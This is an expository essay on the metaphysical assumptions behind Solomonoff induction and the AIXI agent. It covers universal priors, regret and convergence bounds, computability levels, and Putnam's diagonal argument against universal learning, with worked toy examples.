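# Metaphysical commitments built into Solomonoff induction and AIXI

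## How Solomonoff induction and AIXI work

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It specifies how strongly to expect each possible next event, given a record of what has happened so far. It considers every computer program that could have produced the record and averages their forecasts, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent that forecasts in the same way and takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. No computer, however fast, could run either of them exactly, so they serve as ideals. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) opens with Solomonoff's remark that the method can be a "gold standard" for induction even though nobody can compute it. Interest has recently picked up again, and Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff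 Induction* that researchers now regularly turn to the theory when they try to explain modern deep learning.

Solomonoff's method and AIXI are both called "universal", which is a large claim. Most Bayesians (people who treat learning as updating probabilities) hold that every learner starts from a prior, a distribution of belief before any data, and that a prior contains assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. Sterkenburg describes this as the establishment view, and Solomonoff's approach as the one that promises an exception to it. Whether it is an exception depends on what the mathematics assumes about the world, and most of those assumptions are in the definitions.

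### Predicting one bit at a time

The theory works with strings of bits, which can encode anything a computer can store, such as weather records, chess games and photographs. At each step the learner has seen a finite string x and must give a probability that the next bit is 1.

A Bayesian learner does this with a stock of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν assigns a probability ν(x) to every finite string x, namely the probability that the data begin with x. The learner gives each hypothesis a positive weight w(ν), with all the weights adding up to at most one, and forms the mixture

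ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x).

The learner's probability that bit b follows x is then ξ(xb)/ξ(x). Equivalently, whenever a bit arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave the bit, then rescales the weights. If a hypothesis starts with weight zero, or gives probability zero to a bit that occurs, its weight stays at zero whatever data follow.

Probability theory does not determine which hypotheses to consider or how much weight to give each. Solomonoff used the theory of computation to choose both.

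### Programs, coin flips and the universal prior

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Solomonoff induction uses a type called a monotone machine, which has a one-way input tape that it only reads, a one-way output tape that it only writes, and a work tape for everything else. The machine can never take back an output bit. It need never halt, so it can keep reading and writing forever, as a source of data would.

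A universal monotone machine can imitate every other monotone machine. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives a definition in which the universal machine's input begins with a header, a code that names the machine to imitate and marks its own end. The rest of the input serves as the imitated machine's input. The theory fixes one universal machine, the reference machine, and measures everything relative to it.

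Now let the reference machine read coin flips. Toss a fair coin for each input bit and watch the output. The universal prior M assigns to x the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p that make the machine print x, and possibly more after it.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the probability of producing exactly p by coin flips. "Minimal" means that p contains only the bits the machine has read by the time it writes the last bit of x, which prevents double counting. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1024, and a twenty-bit program contributes about a millionth. The preference for simplicity comes from the coin flips, which are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still starts from a universal monotone machine and the same uniform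 coin flips.

Suppose, for example, that the reference machine had only three headers. A 3-bit header makes it print ones forever, a 5-bit header makes it print 101010 and so on, and a 4-bit header makes it copy the rest of its input to the output. Since the rest of the input is coin flips, the 4-bit header amounts to the hypothesis of a fair coin. Let the data be 11. "All ones" gave those bits probability 1, so it keeps its weight of 1/8. "Alternating" gave them probability 0, so its weight falls to 0. "Fair coin" gave them probability 1/4, which cuts its weight from 1/16 to 1/64. (In terms of programs, the copying program must now include the two data bits, so it grows from four bits to six.) The posterior of "all ones", meaning its share of belief after the data, is therefore (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/64) = 8/9.

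| Hypothesis | Length | Prior weight | Weight left after 11 | Posterior after 11 | Posterior after 11111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/8 | 8/9 | 64/65 |
| Alternating | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/9 | 1/65 |

After seeing 11, the learner gives probability 17/18 to another 1, because "all ones" assigns it probability 1 and "fair coin" assigns it 1/2. After 11111, the probability rises to 129/130. A 0 at that point would eliminate "all ones" and leave only "fair coin".

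The real M has every header in place of three, and one can group its programs in the same way. All the programs that share the header of some machine T contribute, together, a factor for the length of the header times the probability that T prints x when T reads coin flips. This turns the sum over programs into a mixture over hypotheses:

M(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program on the reference machine that produces a given object. A string of a million ones has a small K. A typical string of a million coin flips has a K of about a million, since no description of it is much shorter than the string. For a hypothesis, K(ν) is the complexity of its number in a list of all the hypotheses. The weights add up to at most one because the programs that define K are self-delimiting, meaning that none of them is the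 beginning of another. Each program therefore accounts for a separate share of the possible sequences of coin flips.

For a given machine, the two formulas agree only up to a constant factor. But Wood and colleagues proved that the priors that come from coin flips on some universal machine are exactly the priors that come from mixing all the hypotheses with positive weights, as long as a program can approximate those weights from below. So one can think of M either as the output of random programs or as a Bayesian mixture of all the hypotheses.

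Hutter motivates the weights with two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the data, so every hypothesis on the list gets some weight. Ockham's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, so the weight falls as K rises.

The list contains every *lower semicomputable semimeasure*. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below, printing better and better lower bounds without showing how close they are. M itself has this property, because one can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a new program p has printed x. A forecast is a ratio of two such quantities, so its approximations can go down as well as up. It is therefore only limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses eventually settle but one never knows when.

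### Why M loses probability

With an ordinary probability distribution, the chance that the data begin with x equals the chance that they begin with x0 plus the chance that they begin with x1. M satisfies only an inequality:

M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1).

A function of this sort is a semimeasure. The gap comes from programs that print x and then nothing more, either because they halt or because they run forever without printing another bit.

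Wood and colleagues show that the gap is never zero. For any program that prints x and may continue, a longer program runs it until ℓ(x) bits have appeared and then stops. The longer program needs a fixed number of extra bits plus a description of the length of x, so at every string x, M loses at least a fraction c · 2^(−K(ℓ(x))) of its probability, for some positive constant c.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the offending programs can't be excluded because no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability distributions. One of Solomonoff's proposals mixed only the computable distributions, but no program can list those. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, widened the class to include the defective hypotheses, and a program can list this wider class. M then belongs to the class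 it mixes, which a diagonal argument shows is impossible for a mixture of only the computable distributions.

People disagree about what the lost probability means. One can read it as a chance that the sequence ends, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next, with no probabilities attached. Solomonoff described a more practical approach, which is to rescale the forecasts at each step so that they add up to one. Sterkenburg doubts that any interpretation is needed and treats semimeasures mainly as a formal device for getting a class that contains its own universal element. The choice matters little for a forecaster, but it can change how an agent acts, as a later example shows.

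### What dominance guarantees

The central theorem about M has a very short proof. Every term in the mixture is zero or more, so the whole is at least as large as any one term:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), for every string x and every hypothesis ν in the class.

This property is called dominance. For each hypothesis in the class, M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. In the technical literature, "universal" more or less means dominance, and *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls the theorem that states it "Universality of M".

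To turn this into a statement about prediction, score the forecasts by log loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that came loses −log₂ q bits. That is nothing for a forecast that was certain and right, 1 bit for an even-odds forecast, and between 6 and 7 bits for a forecast that gave the actual outcome one chance in a hundred. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so the losses add, and the total loss of ν on x comes to −log₂ ν(x). The regret of M against ν is the extra loss that M suffers on the same data. By dominance,

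log₂ ν(x) − log₂ M(x) ≤ K(ν).

If the shortest program for the true source is 1,000 bits long, M loses at most about 1,000 bits more, in total over all time, than a forecaster who knew the source from the beginning. Over a million observations, that averages at most about a thousandth of a bit each. The bound is approximate because the two formulas for M can differ by a constant factor. Changing the reference machine shifts K by at most a further constant, by the invariance theorem. In the toy case, the bound for "all ones" is 3 bits. Once the three weights are rescaled to add up to one, the actual loss on an endless run of ones is only about 0.8 bits, because the learner has few rivals to rule out.

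For data without randomness, the result can be stated as a limit on the number of wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives this version for dominance in general. If the learner always guesses the more likely bit, it is wrong only when the mixture gave the true bit a probability of one half or less. Each wrong guess therefore at least halves the mixture's probability for the true sequence. That probability can never fall below 2^(−K), so the learner makes at most K wrong guesses in total.

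For random data, the bound applies to the average regret. If μ is the true source, the expected regret stays below about K(μ) bits. Hutter shows that the same quantity, in natural units K(μ) · ln 2, also bounds the expected sum over all time of a squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. Because this sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, except on data sequences that together have probability zero under μ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explicitly states the condition for this result, which is that the data must come from a computable probability measure.

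The regret bound has no such condition. It holds for every string, including the beginnings of sequences that no program generates, because it only compares M with predictors in the class. If they all do badly, M may do badly too without violating the bound. Convergence to the truth requires the class to contain the truth, or something close enough to it. Sterkenburg calls the first kind of guarantee optimality and the second reliability. Which one a defender of the theory means matters because optimality implies nothing about the world, whereas reliability for all computable sources amounts to reliability in general only if every source in the world is computable.

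Convergence can also be slow. After a million ones, M still gives some weight to programs that print ones up to some later point and zeros from there on. If the switching point has a short description, such as 2^1000, the program is short, and it has predicted every bit so far correctly. Under Leike's bound, the gap between 1 and the probability M gives the correct next bit of a computable sequence shrinks more slowly than any computable function does. The total loss remains small because this gap is tiny at almost every step.

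This depends less on the weights 2^(−K) than one might expect. The proof uses them only to put a number on the bound, and any positive weights would give some finite regret against each hypothesis. Hutter defends this particular choice on the grounds that no other weighting with a short program of its own could improve the bound for any source by more than a constant. Sterkenburg is more sceptical, concluding that if dominance is what makes M a good predictor, it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds to the explanation. I think the two points are compatible. M would eventually learn a given source with any positive weights, but the weights determine how large its regret can get first, and a bound of a billion bits is useless to someone with only a thousand observations.

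### From prediction to action: AIXI

Unlike Solomonoff's learner, which only observes, Hutter's agent also acts. At each step t, it takes an action aₜ from a finite set and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The actions and percepts so far make up the history h. A policy assigns an action to every history. An environment is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each percept based on past percepts and actions, and it must not depend on future actions.

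AIXI's prior is the interactive version of M. The reference machine reads coin flips on one tape and the agent's actions on another, and it prints percepts. As before, one can write the result as a mixture, now over all lower semicomputable environments:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The double bar marks the actions as inputs. The mixture assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions, but not to the actions themselves.

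Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI as a policy that is optimal in this mixture. Write V(h) for the most reward that the agent can expect from history h onwards. Then

V(h) = max over a of Σ over e of ξ(e | h, a) · [γₜ · r + V(h a e)],

where r is the reward in the percept e, and h a e is the history with one more action and percept on the end. The numbers γₜ are a discount, a fixed schedule with a finite sum, which keeps the total reward finite. AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum. If several do, any of them will serve.

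With a last step m, the formula expands into alternating maxima over actions and sums over percepts, from aₜ and eₜ through aₘ and eₘ. The agent works backward from the last step. For each history that could precede that step, it averages the final reward over the possible percepts and picks the best action. It then does the same one step earlier, with its later choices already worked out, and so on back to the present. AIXI needs no separate learning rule, because ξ(e | h, a) already reflects the posterior weights that each imagined history would produce. It therefore experiments when, by its own probabilities, the information would bring more reward than it gives up to get it. AIXI is also harder to compute than Solomonoff's forecasts. Leike shows that it is not even limit-computable, although policies that come within any fixed margin of the optimum are.

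The lost probability affects V because rewards in the formula end when percepts end. A hypothesis that stops printing therefore counts as giving zero reward from then on. Wyeth and Hutter work through an environment, with rewards on a larger scale, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 2, but the environment ends with probability one half whenever the agent takes the second action. With a discount that halves at each step, the cautious policy has a value of 1 and the greedy one 2/3. Rescaling the probabilities to remove the loss raises the greedy policy's value to 2.

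The convergence guarantee that dominance provides for prediction carries over to agents, but only for the policy the agent follows. Leike proves that if the true environment has positive weight, then under any policy the agent follows, the agent's estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability one. Leike and Hutter point out that, in general, AIXI does not learn the value of actions it does not take.

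Suppose an agent can press a left button, which gives a reward of 0.5 each time, or a right button, which after one press fixes the reward at every later step at either 1 or 0. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the environment where that reward is 1 and 0.6 to the one where it is 0. Pressing the right button therefore has an expected reward of 0.4 per step, so the agent presses left. The left button behaves the same way in both environments, so pressing it never changes these probabilities, and the agent presses left forever. Its predictions are always correct, but if the right button would have given 1, the agent collects half the reward it could have had and never finds out. A pure predictor cannot get stuck this way, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

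### How a prior commits its user

A prior can commit its user through which hypotheses get any weight, how the weight is divided among them, and what kind of thing a hypothesis is. The toy learner with three hypotheses has commitments of each kind.

Given the data 110110110 and so on, the learner becomes certain that a fair coin produced it, because the repeating pattern had no weight at the start and could not acquire any. For M and AIXI, the assumption that observations have a computable source enters through the same choice of which hypotheses get initial weight. This assumption has consequences for uncomputable processes, strict laws, and worlds that contain other agents as hard to compute as the learner.

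A different reference machine might lengthen the header for "all ones" from 3 bits to 10. The posterior of "all ones" after 11 would then be 1/17 instead of 8/9. After 11111 it would be 1/3, and "all ones" would overtake "fair coin" only at the seventh 1. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) lists this dependence on the machine among the theory's well-known problems. The choice of reference machine is an assumption about how weight is divided among hypotheses, and so is any answer to whether simulated worlds get most of it.

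Each of the three hypotheses is a rule for producing bits, and none describes a coin or a room in which somebody tosses one. AIXI's environments are likewise rules for producing percepts from actions. Defining hypotheses this way assumes that describing a stream of observations is enough, and that the agent stands outside whatever produces the stream. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video-game player, who stands outside the game in much the same way.

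## The assumption that observations have a computable source

M's forecasts provably converge to the true probabilities if a computable source generates the data. A source is a rule that assigns a probability μ(x) to every finite string x. The rule is computable if some program can take any x and any required precision and return μ(x) to that precision. The program can be any length and take any finite amount of time.

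The assumption requires the source's probabilities to be computable, but the data can still be random. A fair coin is a computable source because a program can return the probability 2^(−n) for any string of n bits, even though almost every infinite sequence of tosses is one that no program could print. A coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 or 1/π is also computable. A deterministic rule, such as one that produces the binary digits of π, counts as a source that gives probability 1 to a single sequence. The assumption excludes sources whose probabilities no program can calculate, such as a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. Almost all possible biases are uncomputable, because there are uncountably many biases and only countably many programs.

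M's own class is wider, as it contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure, but it adds only sources that may stop. For sources that never stop, the assumption is no weaker. Such a source is a measure, which, unlike a semimeasure, loses no probability, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the standard result that any lower semicomputable measure is computable. For a measure, the probabilities of all the strings of length n must add up to one, so once a program's lower bounds add up to 0.99, each of them is within 0.01 of the true value. Sterkenburg suggests that the most natural form of the wider assumption is that some monotone machine produces the data from random input, but doubts that it is fully clear what converging to the truth means when the true source may stop.

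### Computable observations and a computable universe

The assumption is weaker than the claim that the universe is a computer, because it concerns only the stream of bits that reaches the learner. If the universe contained an uncomputable process that made no difference to the probabilities of those bits, M would converge just the same. If a program with access to coin flips could simulate the whole universe, and another program could pick out the learner's observations, then the observations would have a source in M's class, which is enough for the theorem.

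The physical Church–Turing thesis would support the assumption that observations have a computable source. It is, roughly, the thesis that all physical processes are computable (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland 2026, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*). People often confuse it with the Church–Turing thesis from the 1930s, which is that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following explicit rules. That earlier thesis is about methods of calculation, not nature, so it wouldn't support the assumption. Sterkenburg considers the physical thesis hard to evaluate. Observation alone can't refute it, because every finite record is the beginning of some computable sequence.

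### The reliability reading

One way to defend M is as a learner that finds the truth. The argument goes like this:

1. A computable source μ generates the observations.
2. M gives positive weight to every computable source, including μ.
3. If a mixture gives positive weight to the true source, its forecasts converge to the true probabilities, with probability one.
4. Therefore M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

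Premise 2 is true by construction. Premise 3 follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Convergence is also fast, measured by errors. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) cite Hutter's result that M's expected number of errors exceeds E, the number made by a forecaster who knew μ, by at most some multiple of √E. If chance makes 10,000 errors unavoidable, M's expected number of extra errors is at most some multiple of 100.

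That leaves premise 1, which is a claim about nature. In their paper on AIXI, Leike and Hutter call the corresponding assumption for agents "rather weak" because the class of environments is so large. Levin and Alexander Zvonkin went further in 1970, proposing that someone who knows nothing about a sequence can assert only that it is random with respect to M. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) instead calls the restriction "really a metaphysical assumption on the world" and considers any particular level of computability arbitrary. His view draws on Colin Howson's version of David Hume's argument about induction, according to which no prior can give weight to everything that might be true, so every prior makes a substantive assumption.

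The hypothesis class includes every model that anyone could run on a computer, so it is far broader than the classes statisticians normally use. But its breadth isn't evidence that observations have a computable source.

### The optimality reading

The other defence drops the claim about nature and compares M with its competitors:

1. Any prediction method that somebody could follow is an algorithm. (This is the original Church–Turing thesis.)
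2. Every prediction algorithm corresponds to a computable measure, to which M gives some positive weight w.
3. On every sequence, M's total loss exceeds that algorithm's by at most −log₂ w bits.
4. Therefore, on every sequence, M does nearly as well as any method that somebody could follow.

None of these premises concerns where the data come from. The statistician Mark Schervish once joked that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". On this reading, nature doesn't need to be subject to those restrictions. The reading also fits Solomonoff's aim in 1964, which was a model "at least as good as any other that may be proposed".

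Premise 3 is the regret bound that follows from dominance, with any weight w in place of 2^(−K). The mixture gives every string at least w times the probability that the predictor gives it, so the mixture's cumulative log loss exceeds the predictor's by at most −log₂ w bits.

Ebtekar and colleagues explicitly allow an adversary to choose the data. The mixture loses at most 10 bits more than a predictor with a starting weight of 1/1024, on any data of any length. If that predictor loses 600,000 bits on a sequence of a million, the mixture loses at most 600,010.

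The two readings use the same arithmetic but give the weights different meanings. On the reliability reading, a posterior weight of 0.9 is a degree of belief that a particular source generates the data. On the optimality reading, the sources are forecasters, and the 0.9 is how much one forecaster's prediction counts in the next combined forecast. A forecaster can have a large weight without describing anything truly, so the regret bound alone doesn't justify using M to work out what an ideal reasoner would believe about the world.

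Sterkenburg compares the optimality reading with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed, but argued that it succeeds if any method does. His rule was to expect the long-run frequency of an event to match its frequency so far. If the frequency has a limit, the rule's estimates converge to it. Few philosophers were convinced, partly because infinitely many other rules converge to the same limit and can give any forecasts in the meantime.

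M's guarantee improves on Reichenbach's in some ways. It holds against every algorithm, applies at each finite stage, and gives a numerical bound on how far behind M can fall. But it isn't quite what Reichenbach wanted, because, as Sterkenburg notes, M isn't guaranteed to converge to the right forecasts on every sequence where some predictor does. If a predictor's probability for the correct bit approaches 1 so slowly that its total loss grows without limit, M's total loss may also grow without limit. M could then keep making badly wrong forecasts, at longer and longer intervals.

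The optimality argument also doesn't apply to AIXI. AIXI's mixture predicts percepts nearly as well as any environment in its class, but the agent with two buttons predicted perfectly and could still miss half the reward. Leike and Hutter accept that agents of this type typically do well only if the true environment is in the class. AIXI therefore requires an assumption about nature, even if Solomonoff's predictor doesn't.

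### Putnam's diagonal argument

The optimality reading has its own problem, because M is not an algorithm. If only algorithms count as methods somebody could follow, M is not such a method.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define the degree to which evidence confirms a prediction. Putnam held that an adequate definition should give a method that eventually learns any computable pattern and is itself computable, and he showed that no method can meet both conditions.

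To see why, let p be any computable predictor. We can build a sequence that p predicts badly by choosing each bit in turn. The next bit is 0 if p, given the bits so far, assigns 1 a probability above one half, and it is 1 otherwise. (If a program can only approximate these probabilities, picking a bit with a probability below 0.51 also works.) The sequence is computable because a program can run p and follow this rule. But p never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. A predictor with the rule built in has no loss, so p's regret relative to it grows without bound.

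Take Laplace's rule of succession, for example. After n bits, k of them ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. This starts at 1/2, so the construction produces a 1. The probability rises to 2/3, so the next bit is 0. It then falls back to 1/2, so the next bit is 1, and rises to 3/5, so the one after that is 0. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is the easily spotted pattern 101010 and so on.

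Adding an alternating predictor to the pool can repair Laplace's rule, but another sequence defeats the enlarged pool. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff induction, accept this. Every computable predictor can have infinite regret relative to one that confidently predicts the opposite and takes about the same time to run. Adding many such opponents to the pool greatly increases the computing time, and the resulting predictor can still be defeated in the same way.

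Carnap questioned the first condition. One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and he considered only laws on which the next outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. Putnam insisted that actual scientists could establish the prime-number law, so an adequate definition must allow for it. Carnap's restriction avoids the proof, but it assumes much more about nature than that it is computable.

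Putnam also thought that another method, the hypothetico-deductive method, could meet both conditions. People propose hypotheses over time, and the scientist accepts the earliest proposal that fits all the data. The scientist eventually settles on the true hypothesis if it is computable and somebody proposes it. But Sterkenburg's paper on Putnam, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, finds that the method's success depends on the proposals. No program can generate a stream that includes every computable hypothesis and no defective ones, and if the scientist can rely on hypotheses supplied from outside, a Bayesian can rely on them too.

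*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) cites Solomonoff's 2003 proof that any predictor with M's error guarantee for all computable sources must be incomputable.

### How far M and AIXI are from computable

Levin's wider class of semimeasures seems to avoid this problem. Suppose one program could run every function in a list f₁, f₂, and so on, each of which always returns a number. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would be computable and would differ from every function in the list, so no such list can contain all the computable functions. This argument fails if some of the functions may run forever, because fₙ(n) may not exist. Semimeasures are the probabilistic analogue of these partial functions. M is itself a member of Levin's class, so if every member counts as a possible method, M is one, and no other method in the class can beat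 it by more than a fixed amount.

Sterkenburg finds the flaw in the step from probabilities of strings to forecasts. M(x) is lower semicomputable, but the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which a forecaster has to use as the probability that 1 comes next, is not. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter gives a simple proof, based on Putnam's original construction.

No program can approximate M's forecasts from below, because such a program could be used to build a computable sequence on which M doesn't converge. The sequence starts with a run of ones, and for each possible length of the run, the program computes better and better lower bounds on the probability of another 1. The sequence 111… is computable, so M's forecasts on it converge to 1, and at some length a lower bound must pass one half. The sequence gets a 0 after a run of that length. Another run of ones follows, and a lower bound must pass one half again,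 since a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable. Repeating these steps produces a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, each of which M gave a probability below one half. M therefore doesn't converge on this sequence, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

The proof relies on lower bounds never dropping back below one half once they have passed it. But M's forecasts are only limit-computable, so a program's current estimate may be above one half and later fall below it, and one could never be sure it was time to write the 0.

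Leike and Hutter had already proved the result in a different way, and they also worked out how far each version of M is from being computable. Their scale uses a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. A function is limit-computable if a program with access to this oracle could compute it exactly or to any required precision. Functions at higher levels need stronger oracles. The table uses the standard symbols for these levels, and "near-optimal" means within a fixed margin of the best possible value.

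| Quantity | Level | What an ordinary program can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from a computable source | Computable (Δ₁) | The value to any required precision |
| M(x) | Lower semicomputable (Σ₁), not computable | Rising lower bounds |
| M's forecasts | Limit-computable (Δ₂), not semicomputable from above or below | Guesses that settle, with no sign of when |
| M after Solomonoff's rescaling | Same as M's forecasts | The same |
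| M without the programs that stop | Π₂; not limit-computable on some reference machines | On those machines, no guesses sure to settle |
| AIXI, near-optimal | Limit-computable (Δ₂), not computable on some reference machines | Guesses that settle |
| AIXI, exactly optimal | Δ₃, not computable on any reference machine | No general procedure known from this result |
| AIXI, exactly optimal, with Hutter's original infinite-horizon value | Δ₄ | No general procedure known from this result |

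According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI is harder to compute than M for two reasons. First, an exactly optimal agent must recognize when two actions have the same value, and no finite computation can determine this in general. Allowing a small margin of error avoids this problem. Second, Hutter's original definition for an agent with an infinite lifetime counted rewards only in histories that continue forever. The recursive definition of V given earlier also counts rewards received before the percepts stop, which makes near-optimal policies limit-computable.

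An argument much like Putnam's shows that AIXI is incomputable. If AIXI's policy were computable, there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows that policy and a reward of 1 at every step after it first deviates. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following the policy. But this environment has a positive prior weight and has predicted every percept correctly, so deviating would always have an expected value of at least that weight. Eventually this would exceed the expected value of following the policy, and an optimal agent would deviate, contradicting the assumption that the policy was AIXI's.

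If limit-computable forecasts count as a method because a program can approximate them, then M has to compete with every limit-computable predictor, and it loses to some of them. Putnam's construction, using a halting oracle to determine M's forecasts, gives a limit-computable sequence on which M never converges. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every higher level of computability. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, says that with any deterministic oracle, an optimal predictor's forecasts always need more computing power than the class it is optimal for. A reflective oracle avoids this problem. It answers questions about programs that use the same oracle, and may answer at random where a fixed answer would be contradictory. But it is not computable, so it still doesn't provide a method anyone could carry out.

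### The dispute over a gold standard

Nobody can run M, but its defenders usually reply that it is an ideal to approximate. Leike and Hutter hold that a model of ideal learning is useless unless an ordinary machine can approximate it, so it must be at least limit-computable. M meets this requirement, because one can stop the calculation at any time and take the current guess.

Sterkenburg argues that a forecaster using such a guess needs a rule for when to stop calculating, because it must make a prediction before the next bit arrives. If the rule is computable, the whole forecaster is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If the rule isn't computable, nobody can follow it. Either way, the approximation loses the guarantee that made M attractive.

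Sterkenburg argues that one could call M unsatisfactory on both of Putnam's conditions just as well as the best available compromise between them, and he concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Falling back on the reliability reading does not help much either. If computability no longer matters, a plain mixture of all the computable measures is simpler and gives proper probabilities. M's forecasts are limit-computable and a program can list the hypotheses it mixes, which is some reason to prefer it. But that reason depends on caring about approximation, which is the point in dispute.

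Sterkenburg also objects that "approximates M" is almost empty as a description. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that, within some limit on its running time, imitates only that predictor. The predictor then counts as an approximation to that machine's M. We therefore learn little from calling a learning system an approximation to Solomonoff induction until someone fixes the machine and says which approximations do better in the short run. Without those details, the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

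Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a learner needs some bias from outside the data. Suppose a learner knows that an unknown function takes the values 4, 8 and 11 at the inputs 4, 8 and 11, and that its inputs and outputs are all integers from 0 to 18. There are 19^16 functions that fit, and exactly 19^15 of them give each possible value at input 0. A learner that weighs them equally has learned nothing about the value at input 0. Past success with other functions doesn't help, because the same counting argument applies to sequences of learning problems. They argue for a bias towards predictors that short programs can produce from the information the learner already has.

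They support this with a sharper form of the regret bound. Up to a constant, a predictor can beat M by at most the number of bits its code contains about the data that M does not have access to. To get 1,000 bits ahead, a predictor must have roughly 1,000 bits about the data built in, and no short program can create that information. They present M as the optimum in the limit of unlimited computing, and cite early evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate it. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a neural network on the output of time-limited random programs so that it would learn to predict as Solomonoff induction does.

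Both sides accept that M is incomputable and that every computable predictor has rivals against which its regret is unlimited. The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues makes M a useful benchmark because, without making a claim about nature, it limits how much any algorithm could have gained on any data. But the theorem doesn't make M a practical method, and Sterkenburg is right that the guarantee doesn't carry over to a real learner. A learner that runs a finite pool of programs keeps the regret bound only against the programs in that pool. Whether those programs predict well depends on which patterns appear in the data, so the choice of pool is an assumption about the world.

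A practical method may still be able to keep a useful part of the guarantee. With unlimited computing time, if a program of s bits generates the data in blocks, Solomonoff induction needs a number of blocks proportional to s/(ε²δ) to predict within a margin ε on all but a fraction δ of them. For a 1,000-bit program, with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about a million blocks, times a constant. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) derives this result and describes how to predict sequences efficiently, given an efficient way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a given time. Such an estimator may well not exist, because it could tell truly random strings from the output of a fast pseudorandom generator, which much of cryptography assumes nobody can do. Even if it does exist, Putnam's argument would apply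 to the resulting predictor, so any guarantee would have to exclude sources with enough computing time to run the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts.

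## What the learner can believe about uncomputable processes and about laws

When observations have no computable source, M can predict them almost perfectly while giving the true account of them no weight. It can also hold a false account forever and still predict as well as any algorithm could. Three examples show how this happens.

### A halting box, Chaitin's Omega and an uncomputable coin

Suppose a box displays one bit for each program in a numbered list, 1 if the program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute all these bits. But they contain much less information than their number suggests, because the first n bits can be reconstructed from just n and the number of the first n programs that halt. One can run all n programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest must run forever.

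The count and n each take about log₂ n bits. This is part of Barzdin's 1968 lemma. Kummer, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, gives the upper bound as 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant and proves that some lists need that much for infinitely many n. For a million answers, this comes to about 40 bits. M's programs must also mark where n ends, which adds about nine bits by a bound that Hutter uses. M therefore loses at most about 50 bits on a million answers and about 70 on a billion, plus the same constant in each case for the reconstruction program, so the average loss per answer shrinks towards zero.

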